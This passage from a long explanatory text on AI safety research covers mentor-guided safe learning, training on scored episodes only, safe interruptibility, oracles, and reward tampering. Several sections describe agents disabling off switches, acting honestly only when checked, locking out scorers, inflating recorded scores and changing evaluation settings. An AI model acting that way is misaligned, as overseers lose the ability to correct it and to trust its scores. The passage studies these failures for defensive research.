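Researchers have three main ways to make the problem manageable. The most common is to rule out permanent mistakes, either by assuming that the agent can always get back to where it was or by resetting it at intervals. Resets are fine in a video game, but Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for them tend to enter every trap they come across, because they explore at random and the next episode starts afresh. This behavior is unacceptable in surgery or on a spacecraft, unless the agent can learn in a simulation that captures everything that matters about the real task.

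Another approach is to give the agent enough knowledge to stay safe from the start. Engineers can list the forbidden actions, or supply a complete policy they know is safe and let the agent cautiously look for improvements. Both methods require someone who has the knowledge and can write it down. Much of a surgeon's knowledge, for example, is partly intuitive and hard to express as formal rules, which is why Kosoy prefers to let the agent learn from a person while it works.

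In the third approach, the agent can ask a mentor, who shows it what they would do in its situation. The agent can solve the Heaven or Hell problem by asking once. Learning is harder when the agent meets a new situation in every round and can't ask about all of them.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, built a model of this case. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input x, such as a patient's scan, and either chooses an action y or queries the mentor. Each action has a payoff μ between zero and one, which is the probability that the round passes without a catastrophe, given that there has been none so far. The agent's goal is to make the product of these payoffs as large as possible:

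Pr(no catastrophe in T rounds) = μ₁(x₁, y₁) × μ₂(x₂, y₂) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T)

The rounds don't have to be independent, because each factor already accounts for the earlier rounds. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. If the mentor would have a 99% chance of handling all the same inputs safely and the agent has a 96% chance, the regret is 0.03. The aim is for both the regret and the share of rounds with a query to approach zero as runs get longer.

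The agent never sees the payoffs. In real life, people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was, so an agent that survived a 50% gamble may see the same thing as one that took no risk. A long run without a catastrophe would be some evidence of safety, but the algorithm doesn't use it and learns only from the mentor's answers.

To learn from those answers, the agent has to apply them to new inputs. The model therefore assumes what it calls local generalization: if the mentor's action was right for one input, it is nearly as safe for a similar one. Writing m(x) for the mentor's action on input x, the condition is:

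|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

The constant L limits how quickly the mentor's advice becomes unreliable when applied to less similar inputs. If L is 0.1 and two scans are 0.05 apart, applying the mentor's answer for one scan to the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most half a percentage point. The algorithm doesn't need L as an input.

### When asking for help isn't enough

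Plaut and colleagues prove that safety is impossible in general even with this assumption. For any algorithm whose queries become rare, there are situations in which its regret approaches one as the run gets longer, meaning that the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid. This holds even if the agent knows L and every future input in advance.

The proof uses inputs spread evenly between zero and one. It divides this interval into many short sections and uses a coin toss in each to decide which of two actions is safe there. Both actions are perfectly safe at the edges of a section, and the wrong one becomes more dangerous towards the middle. The agent therefore learns nothing about one section from an answer in another, and it can only guess in a section where it has never asked.

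Suppose L is 1 and the agent has to last a million rounds but may ask only 1,000 questions. The theorem's construction uses about 31,600 sections. A wrong action has at most about a 1 in 63,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. But the agent has no information about at least 97% of the sections, so it makes nearly half a million wrong choices, and its chance of surviving them all is about 2%.

With only 1,000 sections, the agent could ask once in each and then act perfectly. With a million, the sections would be so narrow that every mistake would be nearly harmless, and the agent would survive about 88% of the time. The theorem holds because some number in between is always too large for the agent's questions to cover but small enough for its mistakes to add up.

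### An algorithm that knows when to ask

The escape is to limit how complicated the mentor's behaviour can be. The positive theorem assumes that the mentor follows some policy from a class that the algorithm knows in advance. The class must also meet one of two conditions:

- It has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its policies can label in every possible combination, and the inputs are "smooth", meaning that they can't be too concentrated in any small region.
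- It has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that an opponent choosing the inputs can force on the best possible learner. The inputs may then arrive in any order, however hostile.

For example, the mentor might operate whenever a measurement is above a cut-off that the agent doesn't know. The class of these cut-off rules has a VC dimension of one but an infinite Littlestone dimension, so the theorem covers it only for smooth inputs. The random coin tosses in the impossibility proof require a class with an infinite VC dimension.

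Under either condition, the total regret and the rate of queries approach zero as T grows. Theorists already knew how to learn under these same conditions when there was no danger of catastrophe. So any task that is learnable without that danger is also learnable with it, given a mentor and local generalization.

The algorithm for two possible actions starts with a finite list of candidate policies that covers the class closely, all with equal weight. In each round, it does the following:

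1. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have answered differently. This is a version of a standard method called Hedge.
2. If it didn't ask, it picks a candidate at random, in proportion to the weights, and sees which action that candidate proposes.
3. It looks through its stored examples for the nearest input on which the mentor took the proposed action. If even the nearest is too far away, it asks the mentor and stores the answer.
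4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

At first the agent has no stored examples, so it asks the mentor. Later, it can act on a new input only if it has seen the mentor take the same action in a similar case.

With one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, the theorem's settings are a probability of 10% in step 1 and a maximum distance of 0.0001 in step 3. If we leave out constants and logarithms, Hedge would propose about 100 wrong actions over the whole run. If L is 1, the distance check limits the danger of each one to 0.0001. The total extra risk is then about 100 × 0.0001, or 1%.

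The method needs the distance check because any of the 100 mistakes might otherwise be fatal. It also needs Hedge, because without it the agent could make a mistake in every round, and a million risks of 0.0001 each would leave it almost no chance of surviving.

Risk still accumulates during a run, but the total is lower when the designers plan for a longer run, because the algorithm then uses a smaller distance throughout. For a billion rounds, the distance would be 0.000001 and the total extra risk about 0.1%.

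### When actions change what comes next

The only goal in this model is to avoid catastrophe, and a delivery robot that stayed in its depot might do very well at that. The model also compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs, so it doesn't account for whether the mentor would have reached a better position. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent with a single attempt and few queries could also earn a high reward when its actions have permanent effects.

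Plaut and colleagues' 2025 paper gives a positive answer under similar assumptions. The agent now moves through a Markov decision process, a model in which its present state and action determine the probabilities of its next state. Some moves are irreversible, there may be infinitely many states, and nobody resets the agent. Regret is how much less reward the agent earns than the mentor would have earned on its own path from the same start. An agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven therefore accumulates regret in every later round. Local generalization now requires that copying the mentor's action from a similar state give nearly the same probabilities for the next state.

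The proof is a chain of three reductions, each turning a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one.

The first reduction starts with an ordinary learning algorithm that receives the right answer after every round. The agent queries the mentor in randomly chosen rounds and trains the algorithm only on those. If the algorithm would make ten mistakes in 10,000 rounds when given every answer, an agent that queries the mentor about 10,000 times in a million rounds should make no more than about 1,000 mistakes.

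The second reduction adds the distance check and turns any algorithm that makes few mistakes when mistakes are harmless into one that avoids catastrophe. The 2024 proof applied only to its own version of Hedge.

The last reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. The agent never sees the payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on them, and the guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The researchers can therefore choose payoffs that describe where the agent's actions lead. If the total regret is small for all of these, the agent's path must stay statistically close to the one the mentor would have taken, and so must its reward. Over T rounds, the agent's reward falls short of the mentor's by at most about T times the catastrophe regret. With a catastrophe regret of 0.01 over a million rounds, the agent would lose at most about 10,000 of a possible million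 points, or 1%.

This doesn't mean that staying safe always brings a high reward, as the example of the robot in its depot shows. The proof requires an algorithm that would avoid catastrophe under every permitted definition of catastrophe, and only an algorithm that closely imitates the mentor can do that.

### Bayesian agents that defer to a mentor

Other researchers have the agent keep a set of hypotheses about the world and update its belief in each by Bayes' rule. Kosoy's agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the adviser behaves. From time to time, it picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best plan for that hypothesis. Before each action, the agent checks whether the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. If not, it lets the adviser decide.

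The check works because Kosoy assumes that the adviser never enters a trap, so anything the adviser might do is safe. The adviser must also have at least a small chance of choosing the best long-term action. Even if the adviser is otherwise quite poor at the task, the agent will still approach the best possible performance, whereas Plaut and colleagues' agents are guaranteed only to approach the mentor's. But Kosoy's proof requires a finite number of states and a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth.

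*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows far more general worlds. Its agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps just enough of the most probable ones to cover a fraction β of its belief, for example 95%. It then chooses the plan whose worst result across those models is best. It defers to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring approaches zero.

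The agent also "respects precedent". If β is close enough to one, it will probably never be the first to cause any event from a very broad class, even if nobody has told it which events are bad. The proof is similar to the one about curiosity, in which an agent that has to succeed in every possible world tries an untested plan because it might lead to Heaven. Here, the pessimist avoids the plan because it might lead to Hell. For any event that has never happened, there is a model that matches reality until the event first occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. The agent can't distinguish this model from the truth before the event, so the odds between them don't change.

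This protection can require extreme pessimism. The probability that the agent respects a given precedent is at least:

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the agent's initial belief in the true model, and c is the plausibility of the disaster model relative to the true one. If w is 1% and c is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires the agent to consider models that together hold all but one ten-millionth of its belief. Letting the mentor act for a while first would raise w and make this easier. The theorem applies equally to good events, so a very pessimistic agent wouldn't be the first to discover a cure unless the mentor took the decisive step. The agent can still improve within what the mentor already does. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions, the agent learns to favour the better one.

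The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Cohen and Hutter describe an ideal agent that could run only with a very simple set of models. Plaut and colleagues avoid Bayesian methods for this reason, but their own algorithm also requires a lot of computation because it has to build and search a long list of candidate policies.

### What the guarantees leave out

All of these agents inherit their mentor's faults to some degree. Regret in Plaut and colleagues' models measures only how much worse the agent does than the mentor. If the mentor has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, an agent with zero regret has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues think it may be better not to use AI for a high-stakes task if no nearly safe mentor exists.

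The kind of help the agent asks for also matters. Cohen and colleagues warn that a mentor may not recognise the danger in a sequence of actions so complicated and unfamiliar that the mentor would never carry it out. A supervisor who only vetoes actions that look dangerous could let such a sequence through. An agent that asks for a demonstration and copies it would avoid this problem, but demonstrations are less useful when the AI faces decisions that no human has ever had to make, as in the argument about first critical tries.

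The mentor must be available in every round and answer in time. The model can count it as a catastrophe if the agent mistakenly locks its mentor out, but it can't handle a mentor who is away for some other reason. Plaut and colleagues would like agents to learn caution from bad experiences that aren't catastrophic, as a person does after serious food poisoning, but their model doesn't allow for that.

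The similarity measure is another weak point. Two X-rays showing spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres usually call for the same treatment. But if the danger rises sharply above 3 millimetres, a measure based only on size will rate two very different cases as similar. The theory requires only that a suitable measure exist and that the agent can use it to find the nearest stored case. This amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

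Finally, the number of queries grows very quickly with the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, because the mentor's examples have to cover the whole space. In the 2025 theorem, the limit on the share of rounds with a query falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n + 2)), where n is the number of dimensions. Leaving out constants and logarithms again gives these figures:

| Dimensions | Share of a million rounds with a query | Rounds needed to bring the share down to 1% |
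|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10^8 |
| 2 | 10% | 10^12 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^44 |
| 100 | 93% | 10^404 |

The limit on reward lost per round shrinks at the same slow rate. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so for any realistic task the guarantee would allow the agent to ask for help almost all the time. These are upper limits, and an agent could do much better in practice. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples would help considerably.

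### Asking for help in practice

Experiments have shown that agents have trouble noticing when they need help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. In the test it could be anywhere, and the trained agent often jumped over it and kept running right. The researchers let the agent request moves from an expert, a second agent trained on the new levels.

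Asking for help improved the results, but when the agent asked because it was unsure of its next move, it usually did so at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because some of the help came early enough. A detector of unusual observations, which should have flagged the misplaced coin, did only about as well as asking at random.

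To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers on the test levels, an advantage that no real system would have. One could see the screen, and it asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other could see only the agent's internal representation of the screen, and it did not respond to the coin but asked for help near ledges instead. The agent had apparently never learned to represent the coin, since running right had always been enough. A similarity measure built on that representation would have classed the new levels as familiar, so the distance check would have let the agent continue.

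The difficulty extends beyond one game. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods of deciding when to hand control to an expert and when to take it back, across 19 environments including mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of what was possible.

A cruder form of caution, quitting the task, has made language models safer in simulations. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The users' instructions were harmless but left out something important. When the models were told that they must quit if they couldn't rule out bad consequences or needed more information, average safety scores rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while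 helpfulness fell by 0.03. Telling the models only that they could quit raised safety by 0.17.

The results varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2. The smallest Llama model never quit under the strict instructions, and its safety score fell slightly. The small drop in helpfulness is partly a result of the test, an existing benchmark called ToolEmu, whose developers built it to provoke failures. The models averaged only 1.0 out of 3 for helpfulness when the instructions didn't mention quitting, so their scores had little room to fall. Qwen 3 32B, one of the 12 models tested, scored all the results, including its own.

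Quitting also doesn't teach a model what it should have done, so the model is no better prepared when the same situation comes up again. The theoretical algorithms work because the agent learns from asking for help. Each time Plaut and colleagues' agent asks, it gains an example and will have less need to ask in similar cases.

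## Training on only the episodes that can be scored

Plaut and colleagues' agents never observe their payoffs and learn only from a mentor, but most AI systems learn from scores. Designers want training to raise E[R], the average true value R over all episodes, where an episode is one attempt at a task. If some episodes never get a score and the training procedure leaves them out, training raises E[R | scored], the average over the remaining episodes. One behaviour can have a higher E[R | scored] than another but a lower E[R].

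### Two policies

Policy A always gets a score and earns 0.6. Policy B earns 0.7 in 90% of episodes. In the other 10% it stops the scoring, an outcome with a true value of −100. B's true average is 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 100, or −9.37, so A is much better. The ranking that training produces depends on what the designers do with the unscored episodes:

| Unscored episodes | Average for A | Average for B | Policy favoured |
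|---|---|---|---|
| Count at their true value of −100 | 0.6 | −9.37 | A |
| Left out | 0.6 | 0.7 | B |
| Recorded as 0 | 0.6 | 0.63 | B |
| Recorded as −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | neither |
| Recorded as −1 | 0.6 | 0.53 | A |

Any recorded penalty above 0.3 correctly ranks A above B in the table, but a rarer failure needs a larger penalty. If B stopped the scoring in only 1% of episodes, its true average would be about −0.31, still worse than A's, but the penalty would have to exceed 9.3 to rank B below A. A penalty of 1, which is enough in the table, would give this rarer version of B an average of 0.68, above A's. A penalty also has no effect unless something survives to record it and the training program is still running.

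Recording a zero also affects which policy training favours. If the designers subtract 1 from every score, A earns −0.4 and B earns −0.3 when scored. Zero is now better than anything either policy can earn when scored, so training would favour a policy that stopped the scoring every time. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports a similar result from training small language models to cross an island in a grid-based game. The models lost one point per step, and the episode ended when they reached the goal or fell into the water. Several learned to head for the water, because dying early lost them fewer points than wandering around.

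Many training methods for language models compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce the ones that score above the group's average. Masking an unscored attempt, so that it has no effect on the model, in effect gives it the average score. If the group averages 0.65, masking treats a catastrophic attempt as if it had scored 0.65.

### Answers that run out of room

Developers already deal with a harmless version of this problem. A language model that reasons at length may reach its length limit before it gives a final answer, which leaves nothing to mark as right or wrong. (Engineers call these answers truncated, though in the statistical sense they are censored, because the developers know that they exist.)

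He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, tried masking unfinished answers early in training, since marking them as failures might introduce a bias. They found that penalising these answers did not harm later progress and made the model more concise, so they stopped masking them. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, trained models to write code and found that the more unfinished answers they masked, the faster answers grew towards the length limit. The two-policy example predicts this, because masking removes the penalty for exceeding the limit. When they masked all unfinished answers, performance rose quickly and then fell. Masking only some of them, and none that had started repeating themselves, worked better.

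Masking can also remove too much. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which many good answers reached the length limit, so the mask discarded most of each batch. Learning stalled, and the usual training measurements didn't show why. Raising the limit solved the problem by letting the good answers finish.

Giving unfinished answers a zero has a different drawback. *DLER* (2025) reports that early in one training run, the model got zero on all 16 attempts at around half the problems. The model learned nothing from those, and training shifted towards easier problems that it could already solve within the limit.

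A filter can favour short answers even if nobody designed it to. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses a filter that rejects an answer if any of its tokens (words or word fragments) fails a check. If each token has a probability p of failing, an answer of T tokens passes with probability (1 − p)^T. When p is one in 10,000, a 1,000-token answer passes about 90% of the time and a 10,000-token answer about 37%. Hard problems often need longer answers, so the paper proposes judging each answer by a weighted average over its tokens instead.

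In each of these cases, the developers can read the unfinished or rejected answers and change the rule. They couldn't do this with an episode that had locked them out.

### Reweighting the cases that remain

Unscored episodes are an example of selective labels, like the unknown outcomes of loans that a bank refused. The medical version is called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* traces to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. If doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients who already look ill, a diagnosis's accuracy among the tested patients is a misleading estimate of its accuracy for everyone. D’Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that, in general, the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions of the system that people want to improve.

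Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, examine the standard reweighting formula for judging a new policy π from the log of an old policy π₀:

estimated value of π = (1/n) × Σ [π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(yᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ

Here n is the number of logged cases, xᵢ is the situation in case i, yᵢ is the action the old policy took and rᵢ is the reward. If the old policy took an action 5% of the time in some situation and the new policy would take it 50% of the time, each logged case of that action there counts ten times.

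An action that the old policy never took has no examples to multiply, so the formula counts its reward as zero. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the resulting error is exactly the reward the new policy would get from such actions. Suppose all rewards lie between −1 and 0. A bad policy takes actions missing from the log 60% of the time, each with a reward of −1, and its true average is −0.7. The formula leaves out the −0.6 from those actions and estimates the average as −0.1. A good policy with a true average of −0.1 would look no better, and a longer log would not change this.

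Reweighting fails for policy B in the same way. A trainer who knows that B gets a score 90% of the time might count each scored episode as 1/0.9 episodes. The weighted average is then 0.63/0.9, or 0.7, the same as if the trainer had left out the unscored episodes. This correction assumes that the missing episodes resemble the scored ones. A better correction would weight each episode by the inverse of its probability of being scored, given what happened in it. That probability is one for the good episodes and zero for those that stopped the scoring. The trainer has no scored examples of episodes that stopped the scoring, and their weight would be 1/0, which is undefined.

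*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates only by assuming that missing cases resemble observed ones with the same recorded features, and that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. Without those assumptions, it can give only a range for certain measures. If a trainer knows only that the values of B's unscored episodes lie between −100 and 1, B's average could be anywhere from −9.37 to 0.73. A's 0.6 falls inside this range, so no number of additional episodes of the same kind would show which policy is better.

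Researchers can sometimes fill in missing outcomes from other sources. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one judge might release a defendant whom another would detain. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine whether anyone observes the outcome, and asks experts to guess what would have happened otherwise. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail even when the record contains everything that influenced the decision, and use consistent expert judgements to fill some of the gaps. For a lockout, researchers can use only the experts' guesses, because scoring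 would not have continued under a different decision-maker.

Sachdeva and colleagues tested three ways to handle actions missing from a log: forbidding them, predicting their rewards, and allowing only policies that seldom take them. They found the third particularly effective. It would also limit how often a new agent behaves in ways that nobody has scored, though it might rule out some of the best actions too.

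### Assuming the worst

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) separates the reward from the agent's view of it. In its model, the environment produces rewards, and a monitor either shows each reward to the agent or hides it. For example, if a human supervisor leaves the room, the agent stops seeing rewards, but its task is still to do whatever the supervisor would have rewarded.

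Learning algorithms often assume that an untried action is good until experience shows otherwise, which encourages exploration. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) show in *Beyond Optimism* how this fails when rewards are hidden. An agent stands in a corridor with a small coin near it on the left and a large coin far away on the right. It can see what a coin is worth only if it first presses a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent expects both coins to be valuable, so it skips the button and takes the nearer one. Because it never sees the reward, its expectations stay high and it keeps taking the small coin forever.

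Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm explores until it has observed every reward it can, then assumes that any reward still hidden is the lowest possible. In their example, an agent has three exits. One leads to a snake, one to gold, and the third to either a snake or a treasure, but the agent can never observe which. It learns to take the gold. This gives up the treasure if there is one, but no policy can guarantee a better result.

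The same rule would handle B correctly if the designers had told the agent that rewards can go as low as −100. But the algorithm tries an exit many times before it concludes that the reward is unobservable, and an agent that permanently stops the scoring gets only one try. The algorithm also assumes that the monitor never shows a false reward. After a lockout, the agent would face what *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a "hopeless" task, in which it can never observe any rewards.

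### What interruptions teach an agent

Overseers also change what an agent learns when they stop it themselves. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, somebody has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers think carrying boxes in is more important.

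Leaving out the rainy trips would fix this example, since the robot earns 1 on every other trip. Orseau and Armstrong warn, however, that removing interrupted episodes is also likely to introduce a bias. The rain doesn't depend on how the robot behaves, but if the operator stopped the robot only when it was about to hit someone, the deleted episodes would be the ones that showed its driving was dangerous.

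Their own approach treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour and not as an event in the world. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it still learns what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Two standard algorithms differ on this. Both keep an estimate of how much future reward each action leads to, and after every step they move the estimate for the last action towards a target:

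- Q-learning: reward + γ × (value of the best next action)
- Sarsa: reward + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

The discount γ is a number between zero and one that makes later rewards count for less. An operator who forces the agent to take a poor next action lowers Sarsa's target but not Q-learning's.

In Orseau and Armstrong's example, the discount factor γ is 0.5 and the agent has two options. One is worth 2 without interruptions but leads to a place where the operator steps in at least half the time, which lowers its value to 1.75 or less. The other is worth 1.8 and keeps the agent out of the operator's reach. Q-learning still learns to choose the option worth 2, while Sarsa learns to avoid the operator. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. After an interruption, it uses an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the operator forced on it.

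The proof for these algorithms assumes that the agent can get from any situation to any other, which excludes permanent lockouts. *Safely Interruptible Agents* also left it unclear whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly, could easily be made safely interruptible. The group-comparison methods that developers now use on language models are policy-search methods. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studied several agents learning together, each of which an operator can interrupt separately.

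*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that an agent's reaction to interruptions depends on its learning algorithm's exact objective. In the main experiment, an agent can do a task in a simulation or in reality. Doing it honestly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns one point more in either place. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first checks how it would behave in the simulation. If it would cheat there, the supervisor stops it and the agent gets −3.

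| Algorithm | Choice | In the simulation | In reality | Off switch in a separate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | cheats | tries to cheat, and the supervisor stops it | leaves it alone |
| Modified Sarsa | reality | cheats | tries to cheat, and the supervisor stops it | leaves it alone |
| Ordinary Sarsa | simulation | cheats | would cheat | disables it |
| Evolution strategies | reality | behaves honestly | cheats | disables it |

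Evolution strategies keep whatever changes to the policy raise the total reward, and they found the highest-scoring behaviour, which was to pass the check and then cheat. Langlois and Everitt argue that the low-scoring Q-learning agent is preferable because its failed attempts make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

An algorithm that ignores an operator's interruptions can ignore damage to its own control in the same way. In another test, the agents could drink whisky that earned a small reward but made their later moves partly random. The two algorithms that left the off switch alone therefore drank the whisky, while the two that disabled the switch did not.

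Çağatan and Zhao repeated the off-switch test with language models they had not trained on it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got about the maximum safety score, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption square for an object to collect. When the test shut it down, it concluded that it had picked the object up. Judged by its score alone, the model would have seemed to accept being interrupted.

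### An oracle that learns from unread answers

Designers can also use selection on purpose. An "oracle" is an AI that does nothing except answer questions. Its answers still affect the people who read them, so an oracle that earns rewards for accuracy might make a prediction come true by announcing it, or persuade its readers to give it more power. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, propose rewarding the oracle only when nobody reads its answer:

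1. The oracle gives its answer, and a random device hides a small share of answers from everyone. They call this an erasure.
2. If there is no erasure, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and people then read the answer.
3. If there is an erasure, an automatic program waits for the outcome and scores the answer.

The reward is I × S(F, o), where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the answer and S is a proper scoring rule. The oracle maximizes its expected reward by answering E(F | erasure), the value it expects F to have if nobody reads the answer. A manipulative answer gains nothing, since the reward is zero whenever someone reads it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) traces causes and effects to reach the same conclusion, that the oracle has no incentive to influence the real world because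 the state of the real world no longer affects its reward.

This design leaves most episodes out of training, just as the procedure that favoured policy B did. Leaving them out is safe for the oracle because a random device determines which episodes get a score, whereas B's own behaviour determines whether B gets one. If the oracle could tamper with the device or its own scoring program, it would have the old incentives again.

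Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If a prediction was published, the company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the network published 6. The network's errors fell to zero on unpublished answers but not on published ones. A network that learned from published answers could have been exactly right about this company by publishing 10.5, because the company would then have earned 10.5.

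The design also makes learning slow. If the device erases one answer in 100, the oracle has to answer 10,000 questions to get 100 scores, and people can't use those 100 answers. The questions must be precise enough for a program to score. If somebody asks whether a medical treatment works, doctors have to test the treatment even when they never see the oracle's answer. People also can't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle, because the first oracle would then predict a world in which they had read the second one's answer.

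People sometimes want to know what would happen if nobody read the prediction. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that a good warning about a future risk should prove false, because people act on it. But an erased warning helps nobody, and if the disaster then destroys the scoring program, the oracle gets no reward for predicting it. The paper proposes a version that erases answers only in the world model the AI uses for planning. People can then read every real answer, but the oracle's accuracy depends on how good that model is.

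### Models that corrupt their own reward

An agent can also replace a bad score with a false one. Suppose policy C behaves like B, except that in the 10% of episodes where B would stop the scoring, C takes over the scorer and gives itself a 1. C's recorded average is 0.73. A penalty for missing scores would not affect C, because none of its scores are missing.

In one of Çağatan and Zhao's tests, an agent is supposed to water tomato plants but can also use a bucket that makes every plant look watered. GPT-5-mini's recorded score was 13.3 and its true score was 3.4. The instructions didn't tell the model what the task was, which may explain part of the gap.

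Their training experiments are better evidence. In one game, the shortest route crosses a square that carries a penalty. The true score always includes this penalty, but the recorded score includes it only when a supervisor is present. Before training, the models did badly on both scores, and the recorded score wasn't inflated relative to the true one. After training, the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, had a recorded score of about 40 and a true score of about 25. Smaller models still learned the shortcut when given a longer memory of past moves and prompts that encouraged exploration. All of these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the largest one's training stopped early to save money. The results show how training can produce a gap between the two scores, but not how often this happens in current systems. The agents that changed their own evaluation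 settings in July 2026 showed that such behaviour isn't limited to toy games.

A model can also influence its reward without touching the scorer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers, and a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) considers a model whose best answers also tend to promote a brand or a political view. People choose those answers for their quality, so training reinforces the promotion too. This can happen even if nobody poisons the data and the model doesn't know it is in training. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, adds that models can also exploit a reward after training, by adapting their answers to the feedback they get during use.

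### Getting the failure into the record

One remedy is to apply the penalty before the agent can disable the scorer. Suppose a monitor catches a share d of B's attempts early enough to record a penalty P, and the remaining attempts count as zero. B's average is then 0.63 − 0.1 × d × P, which is below 0.6 only if P exceeds 0.3/d. The penalty must therefore exceed 0.6 if the monitor catches half of the attempts, and 30 if it catches 1%. This assumes that d stays fixed, but training discourages only the attempts the monitor catches, so the remaining ones may become harder and harder to detect.

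Designers could instead enter −100 for every episode in advance and let the scorer replace it once the episode ends safely. A lockout then leaves the −100 in place. This works only if the training program runs somewhere the agent can't reach. It also penalizes policies for ordinary faults. If policy A loses 1% of its scores to network failures, its recorded average falls from 0.6 to about −0.41. A timid policy that always gets a score and earns 0.1 would then look better.

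A log outside the agent's control could help trainers distinguish a network failure from a lockout, and a false score from a real one. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) cites a 2017 proof by Everitt and colleagues that no agent can do well in general if the rewards it sees may be false. They proposed richer data about the rewards as the solution. The 2026 paper tests whether language models can use such data, a verified record, to judge if a reward is corrupt. The models were better at detecting a corrupt reward than at recognizing an honest one, so trainers who rely on them should expect false alarms. Some models also identified the right action but didn't take it. After a permanent lockout, an accurate log might survive with nobody able to use it to retrain the agent.

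Trainers can also simulate the failure by letting the agent disable a dummy scorer while a real one, outside the simulation, records −100. This gives the outcome some chance of appearing in the data, which reweighting requires. If the agent disables the scorer 1,000 times as often in the simulation as it would in reality, each simulated case can count as a thousandth of a real one.

All of this assumes that the agent behaves the same way in simulation and in reality. In Langlois and Everitt's experiment, the highest-scoring agent behaved honestly in the simulation and cheated in reality. If trainers can apply the penalty only in simulations, an agent that has learned to leave the scorer alone gets the same scores there as one that has learned to do so only when it recognises a simulation.

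## Scoring forecasts of events that would end the scoring

Policy B did well in training because its worst episodes never got a score. People who forecast disasters can benefit in a similar way by stating a lower probability than they believe.

### The best number to state

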